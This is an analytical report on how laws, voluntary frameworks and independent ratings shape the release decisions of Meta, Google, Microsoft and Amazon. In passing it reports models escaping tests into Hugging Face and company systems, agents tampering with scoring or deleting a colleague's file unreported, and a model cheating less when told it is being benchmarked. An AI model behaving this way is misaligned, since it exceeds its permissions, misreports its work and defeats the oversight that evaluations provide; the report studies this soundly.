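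The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk, and its steps are much the same as those Larch's developer followed. A company writes a safety framework and examines each model for at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It decides whether the risks are acceptable and adds safeguards if they aren't. After release it keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, a guide from DeepLearning.AI, lists reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

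A company may also have to bring in outside evaluators if its model is riskier than those already on the European market, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*. That condition allows risk creep, because once one company has put a dangerous model on the market, the next company with an equally dangerous model may not need outside evaluators.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by showing that it follows the Code, and the Commission expects this to reduce paperwork and increase legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Smaller fines are plausible because the Act requires the Commission to consider Code commitments when setting them.

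### Three signatures and a refusal

The Commission lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as signatories of the Code, but not Meta. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He argued that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act.

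The second complaint has some merit, since the Act requires companies to evaluate risky models but doesn't clearly require them to use outside evaluators. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker. The Commission has approved the Code in advance as a way to comply, so Meta probably faces more uncertainty without it.

Google had similar worries and signed anyway. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe. He was concerned about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters on the day Meta refused that Microsoft would probably sign but needed to read the documents first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell models through their clouds to European businesses that need to know their purchases are legal. An approved route to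 compliance is probably more useful to these three companies than to Meta, which mostly uses its models in its own apps.

Meta rejected the Code but still has to obey the Act. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, expects developers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. In practice, then, Meta is also judged against the Code.

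Meta's framework and its safety report on Muse Spark address much of what the safety chapter covers. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark uses the Commission's standard form for training data. Meta answers "No" when the form asks whether it has signed the Code. The form also asks for a list of large public datasets, but Meta names none and describes a mix of public data, licensed data and posts from Instagram and Facebook. It gives April 2026 as the date Muse Spark entered the EU market and June 2026 as the end of data collection, so the form presumably covers a later version too. It doesn't specify which version was trained on which data.

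The signatories' summaries aren't much better. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave most of the summaries it found a C for transparency and a grade between C and D for usefulness. It criticised Google for using one document for a whole family of models, and Microsoft for writing that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

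### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year of the general-purpose rules, the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking them. An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, then postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Enforcement against general-purpose models still began on schedule on 2 August 2026, as the Chinese news story *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026) reported.

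The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine a company for refusing to answer questions, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

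The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Google and Meta did not immediately reply to questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies received requests, most of them about safety or copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

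*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. Such a request comes before any formal investigation. The Commission does not appear to have opened one against any of the four companies, or to have fined anyone under these rules.

The AI Office has limited staff. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counted 34 people in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team, and the Commission has asked for 38 more. The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release. This made it unclear whether the Commission could act when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, according to a New York Times article that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The same doubt applies to the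 break-ins by Meta's and Google's models, which also happened during tests, unless those models were already on the market.

*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that draft rules from October would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a breach in 2026 could lead to a fine as late as 2036.

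### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. If a model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and another 3 × 10^25 to refine, the EU would presume that it posed systemic risk, but California's law wouldn't cover it.

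According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote shortly before it passed, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in the assessment. It must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months.

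The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose model. A fixed baseline of this kind prevents risk creep.

The rules on incidents are narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). But the statute's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers only four cases:

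- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

California's law probably didn't require Meta or Google to report that their models had entered real companies' systems, because nobody reported an injury and neither company said its model had deceived it. The EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach seems to fit such cases better, but Meta, unlike Google, didn't sign the Code.

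New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California acted. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025) compares California's law with the version of RAISE then awaiting the governor's signature. That version would have banned large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law and removed this ban.

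| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company must write and follow a safety framework | Yes, under the Code; others must show equivalent measures | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a serious incident | Two days or more under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
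| Regulator can order a model off the market | Yes | No | No |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU can fine a company with annual revenue of $200 billion up to $6 billion, while California's fine is $1 million. If delaying a model to finish its safety tests would cost that company $300 million, California's fine gives it no financial reason to wait, even if it is certain to pay. The EU's maximum fine does if the company sees more than a 5% chance of paying it, although a first fine would probably be far below the maximum.

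The state laws may also not last in their present form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among states that developers should have to publish and implement safety frameworks, but notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 U.S. House bill, would create federal oversight.

### How the laws show up in the companies' rules

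Microsoft's change log ties its February 2026 revision to the EU Code, RAISE and SB 53. The revision added loss of control and harmful manipulation, so Microsoft now covers all four of the Code's dangers. Its one-third cut-off for screening retrained models also matches the Commission's guidelines.

The law can also give a company a reason to do less than it had volunteered. In its 2025 framework, Microsoft promised to discuss possible improvements every six months. In the 2026 version, it promises to do so at least every twelve, and it wrote in the change log that it adjusted the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations".

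Google's additions are harder to attribute to the Code. It added harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the Code was published, but it had already added deceptive alignment that February, when the Code was still a draft. The training-data summaries are clearer evidence of the law's effect. An article in Tech Policy Press, written before the Commission could impose fines, reported that Google had published none despite its legal duty. By the first week of enforcement, the AI Accountability Lab had found one from Google, along with new summaries from many other developers.

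In April 2026, three months after California's SB 53 took effect, Meta added loss of control to the risks it covers and began publishing safety reports on its models. The law requires a published risk summary for each new frontier model, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. Meta's promise to send authorities summaries of internal risks also resembles one of the law's requirements. But Meta didn't mention any law when it announced the changes, and it was about to release a much more capable model, which gave it other reasons to make them.

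Amazon signed the Code, but its published framework still omits two of the Code's four dangers, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company may have given the AI Office a fuller document, since the Code doesn't require signatories to publish everything they submit. Ergo could be a test of the California law, which required Amazon to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment by the day of release, 1 December, if training the model took more than 10^26 operations. The model's size isn't enough to determine how much computing power Amazon used.

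### Whether law constrains more than promises

Law has changed conduct most where it requires a specific document by a set date. Some companies that had ignored a duty to describe their training data complied around the time fines became possible, and no voluntary promise had produced the same result. Legal duties have also made some promises harder to abandon quietly, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework now breaks California law, which protects employees who report it.

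But the statutes leave most of the content to the companies. The California committee noted that SB 53 does not prescribe particular standards. A developer must describe how it sets thresholds, uses outside assessors and reduces risks, but the law does not specify where the thresholds should be or how much risk is too much. Earlier versions of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The sponsors dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million to meet objections.

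Suppose Larch's developer has published its limit of six successful novices in forty. Releasing the open version, which exceeds the limit, would violate SB 53. Instead, the developer could replace the limit with a promise of "appropriate safeguards", release the model the next day, and publish the new wording and a justification as late as the following month. It couldn't hide the change, and the attorney general could pursue a misleading statement, but the law doesn't require the justification to be good. Meta dropped "Stop" and "Do not release" from its framework three months after SB 53 took effect.

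The EU goes further because the Commission can reject a company's judgement that a risk is acceptable. It can test the model, demand better safeguards and, as a last resort, keep the model off the European market. None of the four companies' frameworks gives an outsider these powers. But the Commission has yet to use them against any of the four, and it would usually be acting on a model already in use.

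The most forceful government action of 2026 came in June, when the United States used export controls, rather than either kind of law, to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. That order took effect within hours, whereas the Commission could not fine a model's developer under the AI Act until two years after the Act entered into force.

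## Whether safety rules have changed what the companies release

A developer can follow its own safety framework, and the law, without changing any of its releases. For example, a promise to hold back only models that the developer would never have sold protects nobody. To find out whether the rules have affected releases, outsiders have to look for ones that a company delayed, narrowed or cancelled for safety reasons.

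### What would count as evidence

A company's claim that it held a model back for safety isn't enough to show that its safety rules changed the decision, because companies hold models back for many other reasons. A model may perform worse than its rivals, cost too much to run for millions of users, or be worth more if competitors can't copy it. Calling a model too dangerous to release sounds better than giving any of these reasons and can serve as advertising.

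A developer's restraint is stronger evidence that its safety rules work when the restraint goes against its commercial interests. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's safety rules affect its decisions, and the developer then keeps a dangerous model's weights private. If 90% of developers with effective rules would do this, and 60% of the others would do it for commercial reasons, the observer's estimate should rise only to 60%. Now suppose the developer instead stops training its best model for two weeks. If 20% of developers with effective rules would do that, and 2% of the others, the estimate should rise to 91%.

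A case is clear evidence if the company gave a safety reason for limiting a release and commercial explanations fit badly. It is ambiguous if a commercial explanation fits about as well. It is not evidence if the company released the model as usual or gave no safety reason for limiting it. This standard will miss some real restraint, since a company that cancels a model in private may never tell anyone.

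### Two clear cases at other companies

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations that could use the model to find and repair software flaws, because attackers could have used the same ability to break in. A sceptic could have argued at the time that the model was too expensive to offer to everyone, or that exclusivity made good publicity.

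The launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June greatly weakened the argument about expense. The two shared one underlying model, so they should have cost about the same to run, yet only trusted partners got the version with fewer safeguards. Publicity may still have played a part, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic put filters on the product that most customers would buy. The launch is clear evidence that concern about misuse narrowed a release. The withdrawal of both models later that month isn't evidence of this, because the US government ordered it.

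OpenAI showed restraint in development. In *Managing Frontier AI Risk* (2026), the company reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In August it had also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

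A pause slows a company's next model while its competitors keep working, so OpenAI had little commercial reason to pause, although it did have a reputation to repair after its models broke into Hugging Face. Even if that was the motive, the pause is also clear evidence that safety concerns can lead a company to stop work. It doesn't show that capability thresholds are effective, because OpenAI was responding to an accident, not a test score.

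Meta and Google could publish the same facts about their own models' break-ins: whether they stopped work, for how long, and what they changed before starting again.

### Why Muse Spark's weights stayed private

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. It used the model in its own assistant and let selected partners try it in a private preview. Fortune (2026) judged the model even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. This was a big change for Meta, which had built its reputation among developers by publishing its Llama models.

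Before launching Muse Spark, Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk without safeguards as high. The model scored 49.7% on the virology test that Amazon also used, more than twice the experts' average. Meta could not rule out that the model would materially contribute to an attack, which was enough for a high rating under its framework. It rated the model's cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks moderate or lower.

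Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect people who kept trying. With these safeguards, the deployed product refused 98.0% of the questions in BioTIER, the biology test in Meta's framework, and 99.4% of those in a set about chemical weapons. Meta reduced the model's rating to moderate or lower and released the model in its assistant.

Those safeguards work only while Meta hosts the model. In May Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company was keeping the weights private because of risks found in testing. "It actually triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training," he told Bloomberg, naming biology in particular, according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*.

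The test results give some support to Wang's account, because Meta could have used them to justify publishing Muse Spark's weights. Meta tested Muse Spark and three open-weight models on the hardest steps in making a weapon. The best of the three scored higher than Muse Spark on the biological steps (56.3 against 50.0) and matched it on practical execution (92.0 each). Muse Spark led only on the chemical steps (66.7 against 53.3). Meta could have argued that its model added little to what attackers could already download, but its framework uses a fixed baseline that makes this argument difficult, and it kept the weights private.

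But Meta had been moving away from openness before Muse Spark existed. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it published, which the AI news site The Decoder took to mean that Meta would probably not release its most advanced models. Keeping weights private also stops competitors from copying a model and lets Meta sell access to it. A high risk rating gave Meta a convenient reason to drop a policy that many developers liked.

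The evidence is therefore ambiguous, though it leans towards safety as the reason for the decision. Meta recorded the rating in a report dated 28 April, before Wang's interview, so he didn't invent the concern afterwards. If Meta had published its rating for an open Muse Spark, outsiders could see whether the framework had ruled out that release or executives had never considered it.

### Muse Glimmer and a promise about Muse Spark 1.2

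On 10 August, the day of Zuckerberg's long essay, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model designed to run on a laptop. Meta trained it by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, in this case Muse Spark, according to Nolan (2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and a permissive licence, according to Constantin (2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*).

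A model of that size can hold much less specialised knowledge than one with hundreds of billions of parameters. But distillation passes on some of the larger model's knowledge, and Meta had rated that model high for biology. To judge the release, outsiders would need to know how well Glimmer itself performs dangerous tasks after retraining for them.

Safety and commercial motives explain equally well why a company would publish the small model and withhold the large one. A free model that runs on a laptop attracts developers and takes few customers from the company's best product. Nolan also suggests that Meta may have returned to openness to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

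That day Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). In early September it released version 1.3 but would not say whether it would publish that version's weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta released the promised weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post from the machine-learning software project PyTorch, confirms that they were for version 1.2.

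| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Private |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Published |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Private, with no decision announced |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Private |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | Published |

Meta kept its promise, but it took 66 days. Some of that time may have gone into extra safety training for the open version. Lambert estimates that this training lowered the model's score on an index of general ability by only one point. He disagrees with observers who thought the training had "broken" the model because it scored below version 1.3, as he thinks they compared it with the wrong version.

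The delay also suited Meta commercially. Publishing the weights of version 1.2 in August would have meant giving away its best model. By the time Meta published them in mid-October, it had released version 1.3 and, three days earlier, the stronger Muse Wonder. Meta didn't explain the delay when it announced the release, so the delay is also ambiguous evidence that safety rules affected the timing.

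Wang said that week that Meta's broader policy was generally not to publish its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities", as Constantin reported. "Capabilities" could mean either dangerous abilities or a commercial lead.

Wang's rule also differs from Meta's framework, which rates a model by how much it could contribute to a catastrophe. His rule depends on how the model ranks among Meta's own, so Meta would normally keep its best model private even if it were harmless, and could publish a dangerous one as soon as it had something better. The framework is supposed to prevent such a release, but whether it does depends largely on how strictly Meta applies it to older models.

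Five weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train more advanced models without releasing them, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. Muse Wonder isn't quite an example, because Meta did launch it. Zuckerberg also said in the same interview that not everything Meta does is open. But his argument for spreading power is strongest for models that people can download and keep, and Meta now generally doesn't offer its top models for download.

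### What changed between April and October

In April, Meta thought that Muse Spark without safeguards could contribute to a chemical or biological catastrophe. Six months later, Meta published the weights of a newer version and said that this version had met the company's thresholds for release.

Both decisions could be right in at least three ways. Better tests may have shown that the April rating was too cautious, which is plausible since Meta had rated the model high only because it couldn't rule out the danger. Meta may have removed dangerous knowledge from the open version in a way that is hard to reverse. Or it may have counted the extra safety training as a safeguard that lowered the risk, which would be worrying because an attacker can undo such training.

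Meta mostly points to the training in its public statements. In the model card, which Lambert quotes, Meta says that the training makes the model harder to misuse when it runs without other protections. It recommends that people who deploy the model add their own guardrails, but someone planning an attack would not do so. The licence's acceptable use policy has the same limitation.

Retraining the model is also easy to start. On release day, PyTorch announced support for retraining it on examples and by reinforcement learning, and Meta encouraged developers to customise it. These tools are a large part of what makes an open model useful, but attackers can use them too.

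The most useful evidence would therefore be a worst-case test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI's researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. To test hacking, they trained it to solve security challenges in a coding environment.

By early December, seven weeks after the release, Meta did not appear to have published the full evaluation report it had promised. It did publish one for Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, but a full report matters more for an open release, which Meta can't undo. Until the report appears, the October release is ambiguous evidence. Meta did extra safety work on the model, but nobody can tell from the announcement whether the framework would have stopped the release if that work had failed.

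### What Google did when Gemini set off alerts

Google's framework has produced more documented warnings. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. It thought later versions might reach that level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. In August 2025 Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a slower mode that spends more computing power on each question, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google added safeguards as a precaution. In 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

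Google released all three models, which its rules allow after an alert. The alerts seem to have changed how quickly Google built safeguards, but there is no evidence that the framework narrowed or delayed the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

It is unclear whether safety rules affected how Google released Deep Think. Google first offered it to subscribers on its most expensive plan, which kept the number of users small. But Deep Think pursues several lines of reasoning at once, which makes it expensive to run, so Google would have had good reason to charge more for it even if it had no biological capabilities.

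The repeated cyberattack alerts are harder to interpret, because Google was still placing a new model below the critical level in 2026. Google may have set the alert low enough to give plenty of warning, as it should. Or its assessors may have become reluctant to declare that a model has reached the critical level, since this would require a safety case and stronger security. Outsiders could better judge between these explanations if Google published, for each model, how far it was from the critical level and what result would have put it there.

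### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google also published its first safety information on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. It released the model on 25 March 2025 and published a six-page model card 22 days later, on 16 April. By then anyone could use the model for free in the Gemini app. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

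Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, criticised the card as sparse and said it left outsiders unable to verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments. Others pointed out that it didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework. Google later added more detail, including on its tests for dangerous abilities. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them.

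The "experimental" label is a weak defence, because warning users that a model may make mistakes doesn't make the model less useful to an attacker. A company that may postpone its safety report for as long as it calls a release experimental can choose when its duty to report begins.

Google may have finished its tests before 25 March, but the delay meant that outsiders couldn't check whether the results had affected the release while there was still time to object. Meta's record on timing is only a little better. It summarised its findings on Muse Spark in a post on launch day, but the full report is dated 20 days later. A large developer that published nothing for three weeks after releasing a new model covered by California's SB 53 would now break that law.

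### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's private preview of MAI-Thinking-1 is not evidence that the company's safety framework constrained the release. Companies often use previews to find bugs and limit demand, and Microsoft's model card gives no risk rating that would explain the limited release.

Microsoft has withheld a system for a stated safety reason, though not under this framework. In April 2024 its researchers presented VASA-1, which turns a single photograph and a sound recording into a realistic video of the person speaking. They wrote that they would not release a product or a public demonstration until they were certain that people would use the technology responsibly and in line with proper regulations. This is a weaker example than Anthropic's because Microsoft gave up little revenue by withholding a research project. The danger was impersonation, which the company's five tracked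 capabilities cover only partly, under harmful manipulation.

Amazon did something similar in February 2024, when its researchers described BASE TTS, a speech model that could imitate a voice from a short recording, but decided not to publish the model because people might misuse it. The decision came a year before Amazon had a safety framework, and it was easy because the company was keeping most of its models private at the time.

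The best evidence that the framework has had an effect is still the stronger filtering that Amazon added to Nova 2.0 Lite after the uplift study on radiological attacks. But neither of Amazon's two published evaluations of Nova models describes a release that the company delayed, narrowed or cancelled.

Ergo gave Amazon a harder choice than any Nova model had, because it was an open release. If Amazon tested a retrained version before 1 December and judged the risk low enough, it could still publish the results, which would show whether its framework had influenced the decision.

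## How independent raters score the companies

Outsiders rarely learn why a company delayed or narrowed a release, but several organisations grade AI companies on what they can see. The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta but not Microsoft or Amazon.

### Google DeepMind and Meta in the AI Safety Index

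The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether independent experts can test a model before its release. It used public information up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that Google DeepMind and Meta answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains, counting an A as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0.

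| Domain | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | C | D− |
| Safety frameworks | C | C− |
| Existential safety (plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities) | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | C− | D+ |
| Information sharing | B− | D+ |
| Overall | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66). In the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind 2.08 and Meta 1.10. Google DeepMind's score has since fallen slightly, while Meta's has risen, moving it from sixth place to fourth. Reviewers raised Meta's grade for risk assessment from D to D+ and its grade for safety frameworks from D+ to C−, noting that it had run more tests and praising its work on how attacks might happen. They lowered Google DeepMind's frameworks grade from C+ to C, and one reviewer objected that the company had in effect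 dropped its earlier commitment to pause.

Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D−. This domain covers safety benchmarks and harm to the public, and the 2026 edition added indicators for major incidents and military use. One reviewer cited Meta's record on child safety, including a $375 million jury finding. The overall score therefore combines catastrophic risks with harms that Meta's safety framework doesn't cover.

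Microsoft and Amazon are missing because the institute mainly selects developers of the most capable models, based on a public leaderboard as it stood on 11 April 2026, while making sure that North America, Europe and Asia each have at least one company. Microsoft and Amazon were behind the leaders then. Both sell other developers' frontier models to large numbers of businesses, but that isn't one of the selection criteria.

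### Ratings that include Microsoft and Amazon

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including all four here, for the nonprofit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% (absent) to 100% (exemplary) on each one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

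Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Microsoft and Amazon 18% each. Anthropic's 34% was the highest. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so all of them could have done much better by adopting practices that others among them already used. Low scores are still to be expected, because the industries that supplied the criteria have had decades to develop their practices.

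Microsoft scored highest of the four on treating risks (28%) and on governance (25%), but only 7% on identifying risks. Meta scored highest on identifying risks (23%) and analysing them (27%), partly because it published concrete scenarios for each catastrophe it wanted to prevent. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance. These scores are for the 2025 frameworks. Microsoft, Meta and Google have since revised theirs, and SaferAI has updated its online ratings.

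In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined an older set of promises. The Biden administration had persuaded 16 companies, including these four, to make eight commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Google met 23 of the 30, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. The average across all the companies was 16.

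Two other ratings cover three of the four companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford, scores how much developers disclose about their main models. Google got 41 out of 100, Amazon 39 and Meta 31, according to Aigazine's *IBM Hits 95% on AI Transparency Index*. Microsoft took part in 2024 but not in 2025. AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rates what companies do about extreme risks, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and preparing for models that scheme against their developers.

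| Rating | What it scores | Microsoft | Meta | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Public record and survey answers | Not rated | 1.32 of 4.3 | 2.01 of 4.3 | Not rated |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Text of the safety framework | 18% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Wang and colleagues, evidence to end of 2024 | Published evidence of keeping promises | 73% | 67% | 77% | 67% |
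| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Disclosure about one main model | Not rated | 31% | 41% | 39% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Action on extreme risks | 3% | 5% | 21% | Not rated |

### Why the scores disagree

Stelling and colleagues, who gave credit for what Meta had promised, scored the text of its framework slightly above Google DeepMind's. AI Lab Watch gave Meta less than a quarter of DeepMind's score. Meta received 1% for risk assessment, and nearly four of its five points came from help with safety research. The two ratings can differ because a company can write a clear policy and still publish little evidence that it follows it.

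Scores also depend on which documents the rater counts. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in SaferAI's first round, in October 2024, and that Meta had overtaken it by July 2025. Meta published its framework in between, which explains some of the change. But the first round also counted research papers and model cards, while the later one counted only frameworks. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research, so the new method probably lowered its score more than Meta's.

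In the July 2025 ranking, Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 50%, the joint highest score, for its commitment to stop development if safeguards failed. Meta replaced that commitment in April 2026.

Amazon's security scores depend heavily on publication dates. Wang and colleagues found evidence for only one of three indicators on protecting model weights. Two months after their cut-off, Amazon published its framework with nearly three pages on security, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 74% for security measures, the highest of the twelve companies. Amazon's actual security may have changed little in the meantime.

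Ratings can also differ because one rater requires much less than another. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. Their rule was to credit any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other actions worked against the same goal. The Index's reviewers marked Meta down for the harm.

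### How often the models cheat

Most of these ratings draw on what companies write about themselves. As eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes, the Index's grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests the models directly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

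Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

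Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same month, in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8%, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that also lead the Index. Both methods therefore put the same companies first, but Google DeepMind's single C doesn't show the nearly eightfold difference between its models. The company's framework wouldn't show it either, because an agent that deletes a colleague's file is still far below a critical capability level.

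Test awareness can distort these results too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2, using a task on which the model often cheated. Adding one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which stops developers from training on them but doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested.

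### Discretion, disclosure and advocacy

The Index has no fixed weights, so each expert decides which indicators in a domain matter most, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. If five experts grade each domain and one of them lowers a company from C to D in one domain, its overall score falls by about 0.03. Two such changes would account for Google DeepMind's decline since the winter, so the decline may not reflect a real change. Meta's rise would take about seven one-grade increases, so a real improvement is more likely.

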